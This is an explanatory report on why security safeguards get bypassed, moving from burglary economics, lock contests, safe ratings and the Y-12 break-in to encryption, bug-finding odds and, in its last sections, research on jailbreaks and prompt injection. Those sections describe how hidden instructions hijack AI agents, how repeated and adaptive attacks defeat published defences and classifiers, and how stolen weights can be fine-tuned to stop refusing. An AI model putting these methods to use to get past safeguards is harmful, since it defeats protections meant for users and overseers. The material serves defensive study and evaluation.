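# Why safeguards on powerful technology get bypassed, and what this means for controls on advanced AI

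## What the argument says: rules, barriers and determined attackers

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing or stealing a technology, such as laws, licences, locks, guards, encryption and automated filters. Governments and companies use them to protect things that are both dangerous and valuable, including nuclear material, advanced weapons and, in recent years, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to an old argument, such measures eventually fail. Thieves pick locks, smugglers evade export controls and pirates copy protected films, so people who want to use a powerful AI system for harm will sooner or later get past its makers' safeguards too.

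The argument is short, and many security specialists accept some version of it. It combines several claims about barriers, people and what is worth paying for, and a person can believe some of these without the others.

### Accidents and attackers

Safety engineering deals mostly with chance failures, while security deals with people who want things to fail. In his foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier calls a machine that suffers random errors "Murphy's computer", after the proverb that whatever can go wrong will. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper on how networked machines prove their identity to one another, Anderson and Needham compared security work to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

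One of their cases shows the difference between a random fault and a deliberate attack. A customer with a prepayment electricity meter buys a token in a shop and uses it to add units of electricity to the meter at home. The designers of one such system protected the token's value against tampering but not the tariff code, which sets the price per unit. People could then make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. A random fault in the tariff code would have been a nuisance, spoiling the occasional token. It would have hurt the customer as often as the supplier, and customers would have complained. An attacker chooses a wrong value that lowers the price, uses it repeatedly and doesn't report it.

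A good safety record is weak evidence of security. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses hardly matters if those uses are random, but an attacker who can recreate the conditions that trigger it can make it happen every time.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) draws the same distinction for AI. Safety covers cases in which nobody involved is malicious, and security covers cases in which somebody is. He concedes that the line blurs. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a user who doesn't know the limits may try again, pleading that they could lose their job. The same words would be an attack if someone typed them with bad intentions. Security work therefore begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what resources, and what the safeguard must prevent.

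### Rules and barriers

In this report, *rules* are safeguards that forbid an act and punish it, such as laws, licence conditions and AI companies' usage policies. *Barriers* are safeguards that make the act itself harder, such as locks, encryption and automated filters.

Burglary shows how rules and barriers each change an attacker's choice. The example comes from *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Glass is a poor barrier because a burglar can break a window with a stone in a few seconds. The prospect of alarms, a police investigation and years in prison deters most people from doing so, especially repeatedly. The law has this effect without making the window any harder to break. Steel bars would be a serious barrier because the burglar would need tools and time, and would make a lot of noise.

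A burglar who calculates coolly goes ahead when

p × V > C + q × F

Here V is what the prize is worth to him and p is his chance of getting it. C is the money, time and effort the attempt takes (the effort needed to defeat a barrier is its *work factor*). The chance that the police catch him is q, and F is how much he would give to avoid the punishment. A barrier raises C or lowers p. A rule deters him through q × F.

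Suppose the goods are worth $1,000 to him and he has an 80 per cent chance of getting them, so the left side is $800. The attempt costs him $20. If he also faces a 5 per cent chance of a sentence he would pay $30,000 to avoid, the right side is $1,520 and he stays at home. If the police are bad enough that his chance of arrest is only 1 per cent, the right side falls to $320 and he makes the attempt. Bars that raise his costs to $900 stop him however bad the police are. In practice the two kinds of safeguard help each other, because the police are more likely to catch a man if he has to spend ten minutes getting through bars instead of ten seconds breaking the glass.

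This distinction matters for AI because its safeguards rely much more on making misuse difficult than on punishing it. ARI's briefing notes in passing that layers of filters around a model raise the difficulty and cost of misuse but don't change the risk of punishment. Someone whose request is blocked can often just write another one.

### Who attacks

The quantities in that inequality vary enormously between attackers. At the low end, a casual user asks for something forbidden out of curiosity or annoyance and gives up after a refusal or two. The argument is mainly about the *determined attacker*, who keeps trying after a safeguard has blocked the first attempt, adapts to the safeguard, and puts in effort in proportion to the prize.

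Determined attackers also differ in their resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sorts operations against AI companies into five classes by the people, time and money behind them.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 |
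| Skilled individual | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal group | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
| State, standard operation | 100 specialists | a year | $10 million |
| State, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists | years | $1 billion |

The budgets span a factor of a million, so saying that a barrier "works" means little unless we know which attackers it works against. RAND introduced the scale in its 2024 report on securing model weights and treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, so the boundaries between them are rough. The classes also describe only the theft of an AI company's secrets, and the figures would be different for other targets.

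Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but already has access to what the syndicate is trying to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the two in the same class only because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment. Rules and barriers also affect insiders and states in opposite ways. An employer knows the insider's name and address, so punishment is a real threat, but the insider is already past many of the barriers. A state operation has to get through every barrier from outside, but it has what the RAND scale lists as "legal cover", and its staff have very little to fear from a foreign law.

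AI agents, which are models that use software tools to pursue a goal on their own, can now also carry out cyber attacks, so an attacker does not have to be a person.

### AI models and their safeguards

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, arranged in connected layers. A computer passes the user's text through these layers to produce a reply. The developer sets the weights by training the model. Software repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further on a smaller set of examples to make the model useful, a step called *fine-tuning*. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A *classifier* is a smaller, separate automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or harmful and can block them. Both are barriers, and a *jailbreak* is a way of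 prompting the model that gets past them.

Most users access the strongest models over the internet and never have the weights themselves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its classifiers and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. According to RAND, they can use the model without restriction or monitoring as long as they have the computing power to run it and know its structure. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an *open-weight model*, and as Rescorla points out, the developer cannot take it back after releasing it.

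### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every barrier has a price. With enough money, time or skill, an attacker can defeat it.
2. The prize is worth that price to someone.
3. Attackers need not pay the full price of breaking the barrier head-on. They can search for a flaw, go round, copy a method that worked for somebody else, or buy the technology from another supplier.
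4. So someone eventually bypasses the barrier.

The best-known statement of the first premise comes from Adi Shamir, co-inventor of RSA encryption. *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports a lecture in which Shamir gave three laws of security. The first is that absolutely secure systems do not exist. The second is that halving your vulnerability means doubling your expenditure. Taken literally, the second law means that a thousandfold improvement takes about a thousand times the money, and no sum buys complete security. Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* covers a later talk in which Shamir said that a defender who wants to stop the most sophisticated kind of attacker has to spend "totally unreasonable money". Shamir's remarks are about the defender's budget. They bear on the premise, which is about the attacker's budget, because defenders run out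 of money at some point, and an attacker can beat whatever they have built by then at some finite cost.

The second premise holds if p × V exceeds C + q × F for at least one person or organisation. It therefore becomes easier to satisfy as more people come within reach of the barrier and as the prize grows, but it does not always hold. For example, a barrier that costs $1 million to defeat, protecting something worth $500 to any conceivable thief, satisfies the first premise but not the second.

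The third premise lowers C, the cost of an attack. An attacker needs only the least costly route to the target, and the barrier the defender is proudest of is seldom on that route. According to Shamir's third law, attackers typically bypass encryption rather than penetrate it. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. Attackers can also get around distance. Russia kept bombers thousands of miles from the front, apparently out of reach, but Ukraine hid drones in freight trucks and had them driven close to the base. Russia could have searched every vehicle entering the country, but according to ARI this would have been exorbitantly expensive for a threat that probably looked unlikely.

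Anderson and Needham describe a bank fraud that combines several of these moves. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine discovered that, without breaking the encryption, he could write somebody else's account number onto his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to other criminals. At least two trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal online.

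Rescorla applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that developers' safeguards on the models they host are modestly effective in a continuing arms race. But sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, which are already good enough for many harmful purposes, so preventing misuse by these users is not practical. He concludes that governments and companies should concentrate on the consequences of misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, that means restricting the precursor materials and watching for attempts to acquire them.

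### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from this argument, often without noticing which one they have drawn: that some attacker can bypass any given barrier, that some attacker will bypass it, and that the barrier is therefore not worth having.

One successful bypass proves that a barrier can be bypassed, whoever carries it out and for whatever reason. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. A barrier that has held for twenty years may be strong, or it may be that nobody competent has tried to break it. Extending the claim from one barrier to all of them requires either a long run of broken barriers of many kinds or a reason, based on how barriers work, why none could be an exception.

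To say that a safeguard "will" be bypassed is to make a claim about particular people over a particular period. It depends on who wants what the safeguard protects, whether they have the resources for the attempt, whether punishment deters them, and whether they succeed while it is still worth having. The evidence for such a claim is a count of what people have done. Shamir's lecture gives an example. As encryption spread, law enforcement agencies feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and criminals could have. US Department of Justice reports for 2002 show that no federal wiretap encountered encryption. State and local investigators encountered it in 16 of roughly 1,300 cases, and it never stopped them from gathering the evidence they needed. Laboratory tests of the encryption could not have produced these figures, though they are old and would surely be different today.

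The conclusion that a barrier is not worth having requires estimates of the harm with and without it, and of its drawbacks, including the legitimate users it turns away. It also requires some idea of where blocked attackers go next. Someone can accept both of the other conclusions and still reject this one. Shamir does much the same. He states that no system is absolutely secure, but he praises postage stamps, which he considers ridiculous as a security measure and which work perfectly well for millions of people. Rescorla has doubts about stopping sophisticated users, but he does not propose that developers remove the safeguards from the models they host.

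Each forged stamp does a small and separate amount of damage, so a postal service can carry on despite losing a little revenue to forgers. ARI's concern about AI is that a model could help someone build a weapon and cause mass harm in a single successful attack. If most of the harm comes with the first breach, a barrier that stops ninety-nine attackers in a hundred may be worth much less than it would be against stamp forgery, though it may still be worth a great deal if there are only a few attackers.

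## How a barrier is measured: the cost and time it takes to break

The argument's first premise is that any barrier can be broken with enough money and time, and a defender needs some idea of how much. Victorian locksmiths tried to find out in public contests. Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851, representing an American lock company, and declared that he could easily pick any lock made in Britain. Chubb and Bramah locks had the highest reputation, and The Times admitted that the British had thought them as impregnable as Gibraltar, in a passage reprinted by the magazine Cabinet (2006).

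*The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of these contests, reports that Hobbs opened a Chubb "detector" lock in front of witnesses in less than thirty minutes, while the Bramah lock took him fifty-one hours of work, spread over sixteen days. Chubb's firm disputed for decades that he had opened its lock fairly. The Bramah lock had stood for years in its maker's shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it.

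Hobbs picked both locks, but the Bramah took him about a hundred times as long as the Chubb. Classing both as insecure would leave out this difference, which would matter to a banker choosing between them. Security engineers therefore rate a barrier by its work factor, the effort needed to defeat it.

The work factor depends heavily on who makes the attempt. A mechanic gave up on the Bramah lock in 1817 after a week, and in 1824 a convict from the prison ships at Portsmouth failed to open a Chubb detector lock after several weeks. Hobbs opened a later Chubb detector lock in less than half an hour, but in 1854 he failed to open a lock by Edwin Cotterill within the 24 hours allowed. A successful attack therefore shows only that the work factor is no higher than what that attacker spent, because someone more skilful may need less.

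The time it takes to break a lock also depends on the conditions of the test. Bramah's firm complained that Hobbs had had the lock to himself, with an instrument left in the keyhole throughout, a privilege that "could only be afforded to an experimentalist". A burglar might have had one night. But most contests also banned force, and a journalist remarked in 1854 that housebreakers found a crowbar just as effective on a Chubb as on a common lock. Hobbs's fifty-one hours were therefore a fair measure of how well the lock resisted picking, but not of how long the door would keep a thief out. Locksmiths began to allow drills and gunpowder in contests in the late 1850s.

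### Minutes against named tools

Safe makers now have a laboratory try to break into their safes. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation now known as UL, classifies burglary-resistant safes by the tools its testers use, the parts of the safe they attack and the number of minutes the safe must resist the attack. The scope of its standard 687 includes these classes (UL, 2009).

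| Class | Testers attack with | Parts attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | tools | door and front | 15 |
| TL-30 | tools | door and front | 30 |
| TRTL-30 | tools and cutting torch | door and front | 30 |
| TL-30X6 | tools | door and body | 30 |
| TRTL-60X6 | tools and cutting torch | door and body | 60 |
| TXTL-60X6 | tools, cutting torch and explosives | door and body | 60 |

For the TL classes, the tools include picks, carbide drills, power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, according to the retailer Dean Safe. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so it stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit. A real burglary takes much longer than the rated time because burglars pause, change tools and listen for noises, according to another retailer, Safe and Vault Store. A safe fails the test if the testers open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through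 it, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. A TL-15 safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, presumably because a thief who can carry a safe away has much more time to open it.

None of these classes means "burglar-proof", and Security Safe Store describes the protection of a TL-15 safe as limited. A buyer who knows the class can work out which attacks it doesn't cover. A TL-15 rating, for example, gives no assurance against a cutting torch or an attack on the back of the safe.

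### Whether anyone comes in time

Fifteen minutes is plenty if the police arrive in ten and worthless if they arrive the next morning. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered computer security practitioners formulas for this comparison. The basic rule, as Schwartau writes it, is

P > D + R

P is protection time, or how long the barrier holds off the attacker. D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to respond and stop it. His example is a jeweller's shop with an ordinary plate-glass window, which gives so little protection that P is effectively zero. The alarm goes off after one second (D) and the robbers assume that the police need two minutes to respond (R), so they expect to have 121 seconds inside.

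A better barrier might be a strongroom door that takes a competent thief 12 minutes to drill through. A sensor picks up the vibration within a minute, and a guard spends another minute checking the camera to confirm that the alarm is real, so D is 2. Other guards reach the door 7 minutes later, so D + R is 9, and they catch the thief three minutes before the drilling would have finished.

Suppose the sensor is broken and the next patrol is due in six hours. The thief still needs 12 minutes, but D + R has risen to 367. He leaves almost six hours before anyone knows he was there. Repairing the sensor would solve the problem, while a door that takes twice as long to drill would add only 12 minutes.

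The rule is easier to apply to safes than to software. Testers can time a drill and expect a similar result on the next safe of the same model, but one attacker may spend months on a flaw in a computer system that the next can use immediately. Schwartau concluded that nobody can measure the protection time of a computer network. He advised defenders to time their detection and response, which they can measure, and to treat the total as the maximum time an intruder might have for doing damage. Developers of AI models have the same difficulty measuring P, although testers now record how many hours they need to find a jailbreak.

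### The Sandia method

Engineers who protect nuclear sites count these minutes more strictly. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) sets out a method that draws on more than thirty years of work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The method counts delay only after detection, because guards who don't know about an intruder cannot use the time. An alarm counts as detection only once somebody has looked into it and decided that it is genuine.

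Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia, brought this approach to a wider readership in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* contains a similar rule for buildings. Designers add up the time an intruder needs, after first being detected, to get through each barrier and walk between them. The total should equal the time the guards take to respond.

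Whitehead and colleagues use the example of a saboteur who wants to wreck a pump inside a plant. We use their route with invented numbers. We assume that if a sensor detects the saboteur, it does so as he finishes the step that sensor covers.

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes left afterwards | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 | 14 | 50% |
| Force the outer door | 2 | 12 | 80% |
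| Break through a wall | 5 | 7 | 30% |
| Force the inner door | 3 | 4 | 90% |
| Wreck the pump | 4 | 0 | – |

The guards need 9 minutes from a confirmed alarm. An alarm at the outer door gives them 12 minutes, but an alarm at the wall gives them only 7. The outer door is therefore the *critical detection point*, the last place where detecting the saboteur still gives the guards time to stop him. The chance that at least one of the first two sensors detects him is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90 per cent, and this is the chance that the guards arrive in time. The chance that at least one of all four sensors detects him is 99.3 per cent, but if only the later sensors detect him, the guards will arrive too late to protect the pump.

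If the sensors on the fence and the outer door fail, the two remaining sensors still detect 93 per cent of saboteurs, but the guards stop none of them. The fence, doors and wall are as strong as before. An inspector who checked only the barriers, or only the overall detection rate, would find little wrong.

Whitehead and colleagues assume that an intelligent intruder knows all this, so he moves quietly until the critical detection point and then goes as fast as he can, regardless of noise.

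### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. In the early hours of 28 July that year, three people cut through three fences and defaced the building where the site keeps its highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) identifies them as Megan Rice, Greg Boertje-Obed and Michael Walli. They were protesting against nuclear weapons, and Rice was an 82-year-old nun.

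The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the site, reconstructed the night in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Several alarms went off, but supervisors did not promptly send anyone to investigate. One officer inside the building checked with a movable camera, which site rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera picked up the trespassers, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass. When the three trespassers began hammering on the outside wall, officers took them for maintenance workers.

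Much of the equipment was also in poor condition. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. Another security feature would probably have exposed the trespassers as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was not working, and nobody could tell investigators how long ago it had failed. The first officer to arrive noticed the three only when they walked up to the patrol car and surrendered. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, the protesters waited 20 minutes, singing and chanting slogans.

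The sensors worked, but by Sandia's definition the trespassers were not detected until they gave themselves up, so the three fences contributed no useful delay. During construction, the site had also dropped a plan for another barrier, and some officials blamed the budget. The inspector general thought it would have slowed the intruders and perhaps stopped them. It might have stopped them if three people with hand tools could not have got through it, but otherwise it would only have given the guards more time that they would not have used.

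The Y-12 case shows how a partial measurement can mislead. Two months before the intrusion, government assessors had reported that the site's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but according to the inspector general, they had examined only the alarm system. The protesters did not get inside the building, so the case doesn't show that thieves could have taken uranium.

False alarms were routine at Y-12, and a senior security official thought they might have made the guards complacent. Engineers can reduce false alarms by linking two different sensors so that the alarm sounds only if both react within a short interval. According to Whitehead and colleagues, if the two sensors independently produce a and b false alarms an hour, the pair produces (T/60) × a × b an hour, where T is the interval in minutes. If each sensor raises six false alarms an hour and the interval is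 half a minute, the pair raises 0.3 an hour. The guards then have to investigate one every three hours or so, instead of one every ten minutes with a single sensor. But the pair also misses more intruders. If each sensor alone detects 90 per cent of them, both will react to only about 81 per cent.

### Who is put off by punishment

The measurements so far concern whether an attack succeeds. The attacker also decides whether to try, and goes ahead if

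p × V > C + q × F

This is the burglar's calculation again, with the expected prize on the left and the work factor plus the expected punishment on the right. Detection and response affect both sides, because guards who arrive in time reduce p, the chance of success, and increase q, the chance of being caught.

By the inequality, a barrier puts an attacker off only if its work factor, C, is at least p × V − q × F. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of getting something worth $100,000 to him and a 20 per cent chance of a prison sentence he would pay $200,000 to avoid. His expected gain is $50,000 and his expected penalty is $40,000, so the barrier has to cost him at least $10,000. It has to cost $50,000 for a thief who does not mind prison, and $5 million for a foreign government that values the same object at $10 million and whose agents are safe from arrest.

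The Y-12 protesters were among the people who do not mind prison. They did not try to escape and surrendered to the first officer they met. A trial might even have publicized their cause, in which case F was partly a benefit. State-backed attackers also ignore the penalty, because they have little to fear from a foreign law. Their government may fear sanctions or retaliation, but only if the victim can establish who was responsible, so q is often small.

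Whitehead and colleagues go further and leave deterrence out of their calculations. They accept that the law may deter some attackers, but not a determined one, and they consider deterrence close to impossible to measure. They also warn that a site nobody has attacked may just have been lucky. Garcia also sees little value in deterrence for protecting an asset, according to Purvis's interview with her, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (2013). Discounting deterrence is sensible for a nuclear plant, where a single successful attack could be a catastrophe and the likely attackers include people prepared to die. It is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a professional thief can be persistent, adaptable and well equipped and still be afraid of ten years in prison.

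Guards can stop people whom prison does not deter. If a quick response reduces an attacker's chance of success from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the work factor needed falls from $50,000 to $5,000 against the person who does not mind prison, and from $5 million to $500,000 against the foreign government.

### Encryption

Encryption is the main exception to the idea that enough effort will defeat any barrier. A cipher scrambles data using a secret key, and a key that is n binary digits (bits) long has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher is sound, meaning that nobody knows a substantially faster method than trying the keys one by one, an attacker has to try half of them on average. Each extra bit doubles that work but adds very little for the legitimate user's computer. The defender can therefore halve their vulnerability repeatedly at almost no expense, so Shamir's second law, that halving your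 vulnerability takes twice the money, does not apply.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tests a billion billion (10¹⁸) keys a second would need around 5.4 trillion years on average to find the right one, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. A million such machines would still need more than five million years. Shorter keys take far less time to break. The US government's encryption standard of the 1970s used 56-bit keys, and one of these machines would try all of them in less than a tenth of a second.

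Money does not help either. Suppose a dollar buys 10²⁰ guesses, far more than it buys today. The largest operation on RAND's scale, with a budget of $1 billion, could then test about one key in every 3.4 billion. With p that small, the attempt would make sense only for a prize worth more than $3 billion billion. Nobody can pay what it would take to break the barrier, although it still formally has a price, as the first premise requires.

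This conclusion depends on the cipher being sound. Mathematicians have not proved this for the ciphers in everyday use, so somebody may discover a shortcut. A large quantum computer would in theory reduce the search from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is one reason cautious designers choose 256-bit keys. But without one of these advances, an attacker with an ordinary computer cannot break the cipher just by trying for longer.

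So attackers look for the key or the unencrypted data. The Bramah lock had a similar weakness, because anyone who had its key for a few minutes could take an impression and make a copy. An attacker can steal a cipher's key from the device that stores it, trick or bribe someone who has access, or read a message on the screen after the recipient's own software has decrypted it. Many systems also derive the key from a password. If the owner picks one of the million most common passwords, the attacker needs at most a million guesses, which makes the key equivalent to one of about 20 bits, whatever length the manufacturer advertises.

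The same applies to the weights of an AI model. A company can encrypt stored weights so well that no thief will ever find the key by searching, but its computers have to decrypt them to run the model. The work factor for stealing the weights is then the cost of breaking into those computers or recruiting someone who already has access.

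## Why one overlooked flaw is enough for an attacker

A company that wants to keep attackers out of its computers has to find and close every usable flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one.

*The Economics of Information Security* compares protecting a system to defending a medieval city in which each family maintains and guards one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city is only as safe as the stretch guarded by the laziest and most cowardly family. In a war of attrition, its safety would depend on everyone's combined effort. Software security depends on both the weakest effort and the combined effort, because a single careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in, while finding that flaw may take the work of many testers.

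### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses an invented example to estimate the defender's disadvantage. In it, a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

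In a year Paddy can expect to find one bug, because 1,000 hours × 1,000,000 bugs ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1. Brian tests ten thousand times as much and finds about 10,000. But this is only 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he has missed the bug Paddy found. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would take 100 million hours of testing. The slip makes his case look weaker than it is.)

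Brian's chance of finding a particular bug in T hours is 1 − e^(−T/M), where M is a billion hours. After ten years, that chance is 9.5 per cent. But by then Paddy has found about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found all of them is less than one in ten billion. Brian would need about 230 years to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a particular bug.

Most bugs are no use to an attacker. If only 1 per cent affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs a hundred times as many hours to find one he can use. Anderson suggests he could get those hours by recruiting volunteers or trading information with other subversive groups. The chance that Brian, the defender, has found the same bug is still 1 per cent, because it depends on how long Brian has tested, not on how many bugs there are.

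Paddy's chances depend heavily on the number of bugs, though. If the product had only ten usable flaws, he would need 100 million hours on average to find one, or 100,000 years at his present rate. Anderson therefore sees more hope in removing many flaws at once, for example with a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), or in making the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly.

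His figure of a million bugs is realistic for 35 million lines of code. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of professional code. NASA achieves about 0.01 per thousand lines on one critical program, or four bugs in 400,000 lines, but spends about $30 million a year on it.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that all bugs are equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian search at random. In practice, testers use similar tools and look in the obvious places first, so Brian is more likely to have found Paddy's bug than the calculation implies.

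### Trying again

Paddy needs time to find a flaw, but once he has it he can use it whenever he likes. An attacker can also win with a method that usually fails, by repeating it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
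| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | more than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | more than 99.9% |

Even if a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, someone who makes a hundred attempts has nearly a two-in-three chance of getting through.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p stays the same and that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose that an attack always works on one system in ten and never works on the others. The average success rate is 10 per cent, but trying again on the same system does not improve the attacker's chances.

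Tests of *prompt injection* show this effect. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is close, and 99 per cent for a hundred, which is far too high. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1 per cent with one attempt and 20 per cent within fifteen, where the formula predicts 38. Some targets are evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts mostly succeed against the easier ones.

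An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had one AI system try to extract secrets from another, making ten attempts per round and revising its approach after each round. Five defences that relied on a model to resist or detect the attacks leaked almost nothing for long periods, then failed abruptly after between 39 and 277 rounds. In a shorter test of 25 rounds, none of the five failed completely, but all began to leak, with severity scores between 0.05 and 0.7 out of 1. Most of the team work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences and so has an interest in the result.

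Defenders can limit the number of attempts or ban an attacker's account. Without such limits, a low success rate gives little protection against many attackers. In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They broke every model, succeeding in 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the model, and the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. The competitors had an easier task than most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

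A long run of failures is some evidence that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.05 per cent, but only for attempts of the same kind. After one AI assistant resisted that many attempts, the software developer Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

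### Attackers who know the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* to defences in general. Designs are hard to keep secret, because employees change jobs and anyone can buy a product and take it apart. Engineers can change a leaked key in minutes but may need years to replace a leaked design.

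A fair test of a defence is therefore an *adaptive attack*, one designed against that specific defence. Many developers instead use a fixed collection of old attacks. These were written to beat earlier systems, and the developers may have used the same examples to build the new defence, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those examples.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove suspicious text from whatever an agent's tools returned. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, this simple filter cut the success rate of attacks from 58 per cent to zero. They concluded that the attacks in the standard tests were too weak, not that they had solved prompt injection, and proposed stronger attacks.

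Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers. A small change to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures. The next year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked by obscuring the signal that automated attacks use, which left the underlying weakness in place. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence.

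### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that work on language models has repeated the mistake. They adaptively attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score how close each comes to succeeding, and revise the best ones. In some versions an AI model did the revising, and in one the attacking model was trained on the results.

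The defences were of four kinds. Some add or repeat instructions in the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate classifier, and some run a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed every time.

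Secrecy gave MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, some protection. An attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while one who knew nothing about it succeeded 76 per cent of the time.

For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues compared a single standard attack with their own automated search on four models. These are the results for two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: standard attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
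|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

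The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested only that attack on that model would have given any defence a perfect score, even one that did nothing.

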